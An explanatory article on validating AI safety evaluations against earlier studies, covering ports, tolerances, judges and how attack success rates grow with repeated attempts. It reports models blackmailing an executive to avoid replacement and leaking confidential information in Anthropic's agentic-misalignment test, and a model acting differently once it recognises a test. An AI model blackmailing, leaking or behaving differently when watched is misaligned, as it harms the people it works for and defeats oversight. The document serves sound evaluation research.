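# Checking AI Safety Evaluations Against the Results of Earlier Studies

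## What does it mean to check a safety evaluation against earlier results?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something its developers or users would not want, such as helping with a dangerous request or leaking confidential files. The result is usually the percentage of requests or test runs in which the unwanted behaviour appeared. Researchers who build a new evaluation often run it first on models that other people have already measured. If the new rates are similar to the published ones, they take that as a sign that the evaluation works and begin the study they built it for. There are few fixed rules for this check. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards institute NIST kept open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

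In a hypothetical example, a team writes a new test of harmful compliance, the tendency to carry out requests that a model should decline. The team first runs the test on three models that an earlier report covered.

| Model (invented) | Earlier report | New test | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 12% | +7 points |
| B | 22% | 30% | +8 points |
| C | 61% | 55% | −6 points |

The differences are in percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. Model A's rate rose by 7 points, more than doubling.

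Model A is the safest in both columns and model C is the least safe by a wide margin, which is encouraging. But A gives in to one harmful request in twenty in one column and one in eight in the other. Whether the team has validated its test depends largely on facts missing from the table, including whether the two teams used the same requests and what the new team plans to do with its numbers.

### Why researchers look to earlier figures

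Safety tests rarely come with an answer key, as a mathematics test does, because nobody has an independent record of how often a model complies with harmful requests. The rate depends on which requests evaluators choose and how they define compliance, and reasonable people choose differently.

There are other ways to check a test without an answer key, but they take work. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency that must pick the safer of several models without a Norwegian safety benchmark. They check whether the score separates an ordinary model from a copy with its refusal behaviour removed, whether differences in score come mainly from the model under test, and whether repeated runs agree. These checks require specially modified models and ten runs of every combination. By comparison, looking up a published rate takes almost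 no effort, and running three more models usually takes little.

The social sciences have a formal version of this check, called convergent validity, which tests whether a new measure correlates strongly with an already validated measure of the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have gone through such validation, so the older test could itself be the faulty one. An earlier figure is therefore, at best, further evidence about whether the new one is right.

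Independent results are also scarce. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Of the results they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. A team looking for an earlier result will typically find only one, with an incomplete description of how it was produced.

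### From a model to a reported rate

The evaluation pipeline is everything between a model and its reported score. Following one harmful request through it shows how many places two studies can differ.

The request is a test item, one of perhaps several hundred. The rate depends partly on who wrote the items and how blatant the requests are. The researchers then wrap the item in a prompt, which may include a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). This wrapping can change the rate a great deal. *From 8B to Frontier*, a blog post on blackmail by AI agents, reports that adding permissive instructions to the system prompt raised the rate of one small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%.

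The set-up also includes the model, its version and settings, and the company that hosts it. The settings include temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and, in many recent models, the amount of reasoning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero.

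The harness is the software that sends the test items to the model and collects and scores its answers. A harness that cuts off long answers could hide harmful content near the end. If the test gives the model tools or makes it work in several steps, there is also a scaffold, which is the program around the model that manages those tools and steps.

A judge then decides whether each response counts as unsafe. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. Researchers use its verdicts to calculate the two most common safety statistics. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour that the judge counts as successful, and the refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. They need not add up to 100%, since a confused answer may neither refuse the request nor help an attacker. *Comparison requires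 valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, treats the judge as an often highly imperfect stand-in for the researchers' intended success criteria.

The last thing to check is how the results were averaged, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a test has 90 requests about fraud and 10 about weapons, and a model complies with 9 of the fraud requests and 6 of the weapons requests. Pooling all the requests gives 15 out of 100, or 15%. Averaging the two category rates, 10% and 60%, gives 35% for the same answers. Real tests also differ in how they average. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the official rate of SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, is the mean of 44 category rates. That mean can differ from the pooled rate when the categories contain unequal numbers of valid answers.

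The estimand is the exact quantity that researchers want to estimate from a measured rate, such as the chance that model C complies with a randomly drawn request on a single try. A baseline is a model's rate under the plain test condition, before researchers add any intervention they want to study, such as a new safety instruction. A reference result is the earlier published figure that researchers compare with a new baseline. In the invented case, the baselines are 12%, 30% and 55%, and the reference results are 5%, 22% and 61%.

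Gautam and colleagues hold that changing any component of an evaluation pipeline creates a new instrument, and that scores from different instruments are not directly comparable. Taken literally, this would rule out most comparisons between published rates. A more workable reading is that any difference between two pipelines could explain a gap between their results.

### Agreement in order and agreement in size

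The invented case looked good in one respect and doubtful in another because "similar results" has two meanings. Two studies show order agreement when they rank the same models in the same order, and size agreement when their rates for the same model are close by a stated standard.

The invented case has order agreement because A is below B and B is below C in both columns. A rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed orders) to 1 (identical orders), and here it is 1.

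Size agreement depends on the tolerance, the largest difference from the reference result that a researcher accepts as a match. With a tolerance of 10 points all three models match, and with 5 points none does. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) uses a limit of 5% for its collection, so the invented team would need to investigate the gaps. The gaps themselves give a small clue about the cause. A judge that counted more answers as harmful would raise every rate, but model C's rate fell, so a more lenient or stricter judge can't fully explain the differences.

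Two studies can also find similar rates but rank the models differently. If an earlier study had found 20%, 22% and 24% for three models and a new one found 23%, 22% and 21% (again invented), every new rate would be within 3 points of the earlier one, but the ranking would be reversed. This happens easily when the models' rates are close together.

Which kind of agreement matters depends on how the results will be used. A company choosing the safest of three models mostly needs agreement on the ranking. A regulator who allows no more than 10% harmful compliance needs agreement on the rate itself, because model A passes at 5% and fails at 12%. Some evidence suggests that rankings are more stable than absolute scores. When Gautam and colleagues swapped one capable judge model for another, the ranking of the models and the distinction between critical and lesser failures stayed largely the same,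 but the absolute scores differed. Their validation used a single set of eight Norwegian scenarios, so it's unclear how far this generalizes.

### Three comparisons that look alike

When researchers say they are checking a safety evaluation against earlier results, they may be running the same test in new code, running a new test of the same behaviour, or running the same test on newer models. What counts as a good outcome is different in each case.

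A port is the same test rewritten in new code. The items, prompts and models stay the same and only the software is meant to change, so the order and sizes of the results should match the earlier ones, apart from chance variation. A gap larger than chance would explain suggests a coding error, an unreported setting or a changed judge.

A real example starts from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. In this experiment a model manages email at a fictional company, where the messages reveal that an executive plans to replace the model and that he is having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model resorted to blackmail. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment* is a port of that test to the Inspect harness, and its documentation lists the new rates beside the originals:

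| Model | Original rate | Rate in the port | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 90% | −6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 30% | −35 points |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | −15 points |

The models fall in the same order in the port as in the original, but their rates are not close. Chance surely explains part of the gap, because the port ran each model 10 times, against 100 in the original, so a single run moves its rate by 10 points. A model with a true rate of 15% would produce no blackmail in ten runs about one time in five. Chance is a much weaker explanation for Claude Sonnet 3.7, since a model with a true rate of 65% would blackmail three times or fewer in ten runs only about one time in forty. The judges also differed. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 with some fixed text-matching rules, and the port uses Claude Sonnet 4 by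 default. The port does not always give lower rates. In another version of the test, where the model can leak confidential information, Claude Opus 4 went from 57% in the original to 100% in the port. It would be hard to tell from these figures alone whether the code is at fault.

The invented team has **a new test of the same behaviour**. The new items may be easier or harder to refuse than the old ones, so there is no strong reason to expect equal rates. But if both tests capture the same tendency, they should rank models similarly. In one favourable example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared two measures of harmful compliance across 19 models and found a correlation of 0.72 after statistical adjustment. One was AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, and the other measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's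 refusals. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same stated subject often ranked models differently, with correlations for refusal and bias frequently near or below zero. A word like "refusal" may cover several distinct tendencies, so they do not conclude that the tests are badly made. A mismatch between a new test and an old one can therefore mean that either test is faulty or that the two measure different things under the same name. When tests measure openly different behaviours, there may be no reason to expect their results to match. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared four tests spanning three categories of risk and found that their rankings of 12 models were essentially unrelated.

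When the same test is run on newer models, the results need not match the earlier figures, even if the test is sound. If the pipeline has stayed the same, a difference can show that the models have changed, sometimes drastically. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, while every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the same evaluation. The company attributes the drop to new safety training. Someone who ran only the recent models and expected rates like the old ones would wrongly conclude that the test had broken. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models behave better in other situations, since Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test could cut the blackmail rate without improving behaviour on a separate assessment.

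In practice people often combine these exercises. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* describes new code for a roughly three-year-old benchmark of harmful conduct in games, along with results for the latest Claude models. If those results differ from the original ones, the cause could be the new code or the new models, and the new models' scores alone are not enough to tell which. Running at least one of the originally tested models through the new code first would help, if its developer still offers the same version.

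## How do evaluators carry out the check, and what has it caught?

The blackmail port belongs to Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the Inspect harness. Its maintainers made comparison with earlier results a routine step. Abbas and colleagues describe how this worked in mid-2025, when the collection held a little over 70 evaluations and volunteer teams were rewriting published tests for it.

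### The 5% rule

Before comparing scores, contributors wrote a plan, tested the parts of their code separately and checked each other's work on a portion of the data. Reviewers also read logs to make sure that a strong model or a person could complete the test items. A broken tool can make every model fail, and the low scores would look like a finding about the models.

Contributors then ran frontier models (the most capable ones available) on part of the test and compared the results with those of the reference implementation, which is usually the original researchers' code. The results had to agree within "+/-5% deviation", and contributors had to look for the cause of any larger difference.

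Abbas and colleagues don't specify whether they mean 5 percentage points or 5% of the reference result. The difference hardly matters for a capability test with scores around 90%, where the limits would be 5 points and 4.5 points, but safety rates are often much lower. Suppose the reference result is an attack success rate of 4% on 200 requests. A limit of 5 points would accept anything from 0% to 9%, which includes a model that never complies and one that complies more than twice as often as reported. A limit of 5% of the reference result would accept only 3.8% to 4.2%, so the model would have to comply with exactly eight of the 200 requests. Neither limit works well for rare behaviours, and even for common ones, the number of items determines how often a 5-point limit gives the wrong verdict.

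Cost also limits the check. The maintainers told contributors to run the whole test where they could, but many ran a random subset, capped at $100 or 10 to 20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. In another invented example, a model complies with 6 of 300 harmful requests, a rate of 2%. A random tenth of the test contains 30 requests, and slightly more than half the time it will include none of the six. The new rate would then be 0%, which is within 5 points of the reference result, even though the contributor had seen no cases of the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

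Repeating each item reduces a different source of noise, the randomness in a model's answers. To choose the number of repeats, Abbas and colleagues run a model ten times on 100 randomly chosen items. They measure how much its scores vary on the same item and how much its average score varies from item to item. Once the within-item variance divided by the number of repeats is much smaller than the between-item variance, they consider further repeats a waste of money. With invented variances of 0.08 within items and 0.12 between them, eight repeats would reduce the first to 0.01, leaving little reason to continue.

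This reasoning suits a team that wants to know how a model would do on similar items, but it fits a port less well. If the old and new code run on identical items, the choice of items affects both scores equally, so chance differences come mainly from randomness in the answers. More repeats could therefore still be worthwhile.

Tests of AI agents are harder to check against earlier results because they often have few tasks, and a model may fail all of them. If the new and earlier scores are both zero, the match is almost no evidence that the code is correct. In such cases the maintainers required contributors to read the logs and rule out obvious, fixable failures.

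Abbas and colleagues say that deviations from earlier results were fairly common, which they attribute to researchers not publishing exact settings, such as the temperature or the specific endpoint (the online service used to reach the model). They also list buggy reference implementations among the field's obstacles, so sometimes the older result was the faulty one. They do not tally the causes, so it is hard to say how often the rule exposed an error in the new code.

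A test can still enter the collection if its results deviate from the original. In the blackmail port, the rates for all four models differed from the original rates by more than 5 points, and Inspect Evals published the port with the differences listed in its documentation. In practice, the rule seems to require investigating and disclosing deviations.

### Looser rules for a larger collection

The project's written instructions are less strict about numbers than the 2025 rule. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, which the project now labels as legacy, tells contributors to pick a test with at least one published result. They should try the code on about five items with a cheap model, recompute a few scores by hand, and then compare their overall scores with the published ones in a small table. They should also document "acceptable discrepancies", such as minor differences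 due to prompt formatting or randomness, but the guide sets no limit on their size.

Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents that help with the collection, sets a much smaller budget than the one Abbas and colleagues describe. To replicate the original paper, the agent recommends three suitable models from at least two companies and plans to run each on the whole test, or on as much of it as $5 of computing covers. If the money covers fewer than 20 items, the agent must warn that the run is too small. Even with 20 items, a single answer changes the rate by 5 points. When the agent can't find three suitable models, it fills the list with current frontier models. An older paper will have no figures for these models, so their runs show that the code works from start to finish but can't be compared with the original results.

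Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. It had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and according to its *About the Register*, the maintainers could no longer sustain quality and compatibility in a single package. Researchers now keep new evaluations in their own repositories and add a listing that points to a fixed version of the code. The results of most quality tests inform users but do not block a submission.

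Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still includes an expectation that baseline results exist for at least one frontier model, so that maintainers can confirm similar performance. Under the register's rules, however, the contributor guidelines are "not mandatory". The automatic checks establish that the code exists, is set up to run under Inspect, has an accurate description and poses no obvious security risk. They don't compare scores with published ones. Contributors can attach a report of their own results, tied to the version of the code that produced them. A listing alone doesn't show that anyone has compared the scores, so users who care about agreement with earlier studies should look for such a report.

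By the release of UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the project had also begun accepting code changes only from pre-approved contributors. Everyone else describes the problem and uploads logs that demonstrate it. This is a sensible trade because maintainers can use the logs to identify an error that a surprising score only suggests.

EleutherAI, a research group that maintains another widely used harness, is more pessimistic about comparing scores across software. In *Evaluating LLMs*, the group calls it "prohibitively difficult" to expect results from one codebase to transfer directly to another, and complains that papers often lack the code or detail needed to replicate them. Its solution is to run every model on the same inputs in the same code. Contributors add a test mainly by writing a short configuration file, and the rest of the software stays the same for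 everyone.

With shared evaluation code, a researcher can rerun an old model beside a new one, which removes one reason for comparing the new score with an old published one. Rerunning the models can't show that the code is correct, because an error in a task's configuration would affect every model run on it. The project's checklist for new tasks therefore also asks contributors whether they have compared their version with the original paper's reference implementation, if there is one.

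### Three institutes test one model

The best-documented problem caught by this check comes from an exercise with no published reference result. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and compared their scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The institutes knew that some of the tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, and they wanted to learn how joint testing works.

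The evaluators used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. They used SQuAD 2.0 to check whether the model makes things up.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96.2, at first 89.9 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
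| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved problems before the real one and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight problems, but Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that the gap came from differences in output parsing (how software extracts the final answer from the model's text) and in the limits on the length of the model's reasoning.

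A length limit or an answer parser can cause a correct answer to be recorded as a mistake. A model that hits the length limit halfway through a calculation never states its result, and a parser that expects the answer in one format may miss it in another. After the repair, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the errors it had recorded came from the pipeline.

The choice of reference result could have determined whether the check caught the bug. Singapore's first result was only 4.9 points below the British one, so a team that allowed a 5-point difference from the British figure would have declared a match and kept the bug. The same team would have found the bug if it had used the American figure. If the limit were 5% of the reference result, the comparison with the British figure would also have failed, though barely.

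After the repair, the British and American results still differed by 1.6 points. If the margins in the table are standard errors, which the network doesn't specify, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. Comparing the answers problem by problem would be a better test of whether the gap is due to chance than comparing the two totals.

The exercise gives an encouraging picture of what the check can find, but the conditions were unusually good. The technical staff met weekly, the model's weights were public, and each team could read the others' code and transcripts. A researcher comparing a new rate with a figure in an old paper usually has none of these advantages. The teams investigated because one score stood out. If all three had used the same faulty parser, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to look for the error.

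Mathematics problems also have an answer key, which safety tests usually lack, so the teams could easily tell when the software had marked a correct answer wrong. A lost answer makes a model look worse at mathematics, but in a safety test the software may count a missing or cut-off reply as harmless, which makes the model look safer than it is. People may be less inclined to look for that kind of bug.

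The gaps on SQuAD 2.0 were larger, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) ranging from 73.3 to 82.7. Repairing code would not have closed them, because the teams had deliberately written different prompts to see how much difference that would make. Unlike the British team, the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the 9.4-point gap between them.

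The British figure is for the model with basic instructions, and the American one is for the model after some effort to get the best out of it, so there is no single correct score for the teams to converge on. The network responded by reporting a range of results across prompting strategies. It also concluded that teams should clarify their methods before testing, for example through pre-registration, in which researchers write down their plans before they collect data. For anyone checking a new safety evaluation, a gap of nearly 10 points may therefore call for a better description of both results rather than a change to the code.

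The exercise included a third test, of knowledge in fourteen languages, but only the American institute ran it, so its results could not be compared with another team's.

The network's second and third joint exercises, both held in 2025, dealt with safety more directly. The second tested models' safeguards in ten languages and compared the verdicts of judge models with those of human reviewers. The third tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These exercises extended joint testing to translation, judging and scaffolds, which can all change a measured safety rate but had mattered little for school mathematics in English.

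### Re-measuring self-preference

The institutes had set out to run the same tests. Researchers at Anthropic tried something harder, which was to build a new pipeline for a behaviour the company had already measured. That behaviour was self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally. In a typical test, the model is given several summaries of similar quality, told that it wrote one of them, and asked which is best. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model, Anthropic had identified Sonnet 4.5 as the least biased of the Claude models it compared.

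*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement with a tool that generates its own tests. A researcher describes a behaviour and can add example conversations. One model then invents scenarios, a model plays them out with the target model, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. For self-preference, the researchers ran three sets of 50 scenarios on each of four Claude models, and the models ranked in the same order as in the system card.

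The sizes of the results can't be compared, because the two pipelines report different quantities. The system card reports the percentage change in how often a model picks an option once that option is tied to the model's identity, while Bloom reports the share of all transcripts in which the model favours itself. Suppose a model picks a certain summary 25% of the time when it has no label and 35% of the time when it is labelled with the model's name. The same behaviour could correctly be reported as a rise of 10 percentage points, a 40% increase over the starting rate, or a 35% share of self-favouring choices.

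The matching order is decent evidence that Bloom measured what the system card's test had measured, but the two were not very independent. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts that imitated the system card's test. Without the examples, it drifted towards a different kind of scenario, which they considered equally valid, and the rates were lower. Claude Opus 4.1 was also both one of the models tested and the model running the evaluation. In a separate check on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, the highest of the judges they tried. This supports its judgement in general but doesn't rule out a bias in its own favour on this question.

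They also changed settings one at a time to see whether the order stayed the same. They measured this with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement among the rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

| Setting that varied | Kendall's W | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of example transcripts (0 to 4) | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Maximum length of the conversation (1 to 10 turns) | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning effort of the evaluator model (four levels) | 0.38 | 0.21 |

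The p-value is the probability that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well by chance. For the evaluator's reasoning effort it is about one in five, so the order of the models depended a good deal on that setting. Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased in nearly every configuration, so the result Anthropic had emphasised in the system card held up well. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 changed places, and a different reasoning setting could have produced another order among them, so the full four-model ranking is weaker support for Bloom than it first appears.

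The target model's own reasoning effort separately affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when Gupta and colleagues let it reason more, with the biggest drop between the medium and high settings. Bias fell because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, not because it spread its choices more evenly. An earlier study that ran Sonnet 4 with little reasoning would thus report a higher rate of bias than a new study that allowed more, even if both pipelines worked perfectly.

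Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and it tended to show less self-preference in those transcripts. Its rate of self-preference rose slightly when the researchers removed transcripts that had signs of this awareness or other flaws, such as unrealistic scenarios. Recognising the test may therefore explain some of its good result, though apparently not much.

To support Bloom, Gupta and colleagues relied more on whether it could tell ordinary models from deliberately altered ones than on this comparison. They consider direct comparisons with existing benchmarks unreliable because the scenarios are unlikely to match.

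### What official guidance recommends

Two official documents from 2026 cover this kind of work, both written mainly for capability tests. In January, NIST released a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, with sections on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. According to a passage that Princeton University researchers quote in their comments, the draft focuses on capabilities, "although many practices also apply" to other properties, such as robustness. The second document builds on that draft and gives more specific advice on comparing new results with old ones. It comes from the group that ran the joint exercises, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

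When choosing a test, evaluators should consider whether others have already reported results on it, since those results can help with validation. They should start with small runs to confirm that the logs are complete and the results are broadly in the expected range, then alternate between small debugging runs and larger ones before starting the full evaluation. When they find a problem, they should record it, decide whether to rerun the affected part, and note any fix.

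The network gives one reason for comparing scores with published ones: the model may not be running properly. The company hosting it may have compressed it to save money (quantisation), or a software fault may garble the messages it receives. Average scores alone often don't reveal these problems. Evaluators should therefore check that their results broadly match the developer's scores or other published evaluations, and investigate any "substantial discrepancies".

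The network does not quantify "broadly" or "substantial". It recommends making this comparison on the exploratory set, a small group of items reserved for early experiments, and elsewhere suggests two to five items for that set. With five items, the only possible scores are 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. A model that produces gibberish would stand out, but the GSM8K bug, which lowered Singapore's score by about 6 points, would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. Catching errors of that size requires comparing results on many more items.

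The network also recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model should do so on one set of items and report results from another, untouched set. The same precaution makes sense when a team adjusts its pipeline after a mismatch. If the team tries one temperature after another until the new rate equals the published one, the agreement shows only that some setting could produce that rate. Agreement on fresh items would be better evidence, as would finding out which temperature the original researchers used.

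The network says that evaluators comparing models should always score every model's answers the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out what each model can do at its best. By that standard, the institutes' gap on GSM8K was a defect, because parsing is part of scoring. The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was legitimate as long as each team said what it was trying to measure.

The network also wants evaluators to keep full logs from both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, the host, the exact code version and all the settings. Deviations in Inspect Evals are so hard to explain because these records are missing. Not everyone will publish them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), points out that developers, government agencies and independent researchers have different disclosure habits because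 their roles and interests differ.

The network's document does not cover most safety evaluations. It excludes tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests, and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It also leaves agent evaluations largely to other guides, and does not explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. A team with a new test of harmful compliance or blackmail therefore has to adapt advice written for other kinds of tests.

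Before comparing safety rates, the team could run a well-documented capability test on the same hosted model. If the model does much worse than its developer reported, the likely problem is the hosting or the settings, which the team can fix first. If the capability score is normal, a gap in the safety rates more likely comes from the safety test's requests, prompts or judge.

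## When do two safety rates measure the same quantity?

Two rates can also differ because the studies measured different things. One study may report how often a model complies when asked once, and another how often it complies at least once when asked fifty times. Both figures can be right, and the gap between them is not evidence about whether the newer test works. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2025 NeurIPS position paper by Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, explains when researchers can compare such rates. It is about attack success rates, but most of the argument applies to any rate that depends on a set of requests and a judge.

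### What a rate estimates

In Chouldechova and colleagues' scheme, researchers define the quantity that a rate estimates (the estimand) by choosing the success criteria (which answers count as harmful), the distribution of requests that the test items represent, and the test conditions, such as the model's settings and what an attacker may do. They also decide how to combine several attempts at one request into a single verdict.

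A comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two requirements. The quantities the rates are meant to measure, called estimands, must be comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each rate must also measure its own estimand accurately, which they call measurement validity.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first requirement with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on the standard one. If the trial is large enough, it supports the claim that the new treatment improves three-year survival, though calling it "superior" also depends on side effects and cost. Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would not make that comparison valid, because the two figures measure different things.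 No reasonable medical study would make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that similar ones are common in work on attack success rates.

Two tests can meet this requirement without using identical procedures. A test of toxic language for a system used in Canada needs both French and English items, and the two sets can measure the same thing if they share a definition of toxicity. Identical procedures can also measure different things. If a developer trains a new model on the test items, the old test no longer measures for that model what it measured for its predecessor. The requirement is milder than the rule Gautam and colleagues proposed, under which any change to the pipeline makes scores incomparable. A new test can measure the old quantity, but its builders have to give reasons for thinking so.

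Some published rates don't measure what they are said to measure because the requests don't match the stated subject. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of them, and in some categories with 80% or more. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that a model could reasonably answer, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A new test with requests that are actually harmful should produce lower rates, so a close match with the published rates would be a reason to check the new requests.

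### Counting attempts

In many papers, "attack success rate" means the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeeded. The share of requests grows with the number of attempts.

Suppose a model complies with a certain request 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses fifty times in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that it complies at least once is about 64%. For the same model and requests like this one, a paper that counts single attempts would report 2%, and a paper that allows fifty attempts would report 64%.

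Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of two different quantities in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The older attack got one answer per request. The new one got 392, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising answer. A request with only a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. These two figures therefore can't show that the new attack is better, though it may well be.

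To test the effect of repetition alone, they sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each, with no attack and an unusually high temperature of 2.0. The model gave at least one answer that their judge counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In Chu and colleagues' own comparison of 17 attack methods, which allowed about fifty attempts per request, the best method reached 88% on this model and most stayed below 60%. The results are only roughly comparable, because the two teams used different judges and many of the requests were mild to begin with, but they still suggest that much of a sophisticated attack's score may come from the number of attempts.

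The calculation that turned 2% into 64% assumes that every request has the same chance of success. In practice some requests are much easier to get through than others, and applying the formula to an average rate then gives an answer that is too high. Here are three invented tests, all with an average success rate of 2% on a single attempt:

| How the chances vary between requests (invented) | One attempt | At least one success in 50 |
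| --- | --- | --- |
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| Most chances are close to zero, a few are much higher | 2% | 31% |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 2% | 10% |

In the last row, at least one of fifty attempts is almost certain to succeed on each request in the vulnerable tenth, and none can succeed on the others. The first row shows the highest figure that independent attempts with an average success rate of 2% can produce. If the success rate varies between requests, the figure is lower, because further attempts on a request that has already succeeded add nothing.

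The middle row uses a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average chance is α/(α+β). The average chance that N attempts all fail is a product of N fractions:

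β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+N−1)/(α+β+N−1)

With α = 0.2 and β = 9.8, the average success rate is 2%. The product for fifty attempts has factors running from 9.8/10 to 58.8/59 and equals 0.69, so the chance of at least one success is 31%. For large N, the share of requests that have never succeeded after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^−α, so α determines how fast the risk grows. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

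They also found that the number of attempts can change a ranking. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. Two studies could therefore disagree about which attack is stronger, or which model is safer, only because one of them allowed more attempts.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes approach may do better than the formula predicts. A model with no randomness would give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so repeating the prompt would not raise the attacker's chance of success.

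*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. If each attempt has a 90% chance, five attempts give a rate of 59% under this rule and over 99.9% under the usual rule, which requires only one success. Labels don't reliably show which rule a paper uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that in one paper "Top-1" means the share of requests on which any variant of an attack succeeds, while in another it means the success rate of the single best variant. If two variants each worked on a different half of the requests, the first definition would give 100% and the second 50%.

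A team that used a different number of attempts from the published study can still run a limited check. If the requests, settings and judge are the same, the share of requests that succeed on one attempt can't exceed the share that succeed at least once in ten attempts, except by chance. If the earlier paper reports 20% for ten attempts and the new test finds 30% for one, something besides the number of attempts must differ. It is better to match the earlier number of attempts and save the verdict on each one, so that the team can calculate both rates.

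### How judge errors change a rate

Even when two studies define the same estimand, their judges can make different mistakes. Let p be the share of answers that are truly harmful by the study's own criteria. The judge's true-positive rate is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The observed rate adds up both kinds of flagged answer:

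observed rate = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

In this invented example, the same judge scores 1,000 answers from each of two models:

| | Model D | Model E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate of harmful answers | 10% | 15% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 2% |
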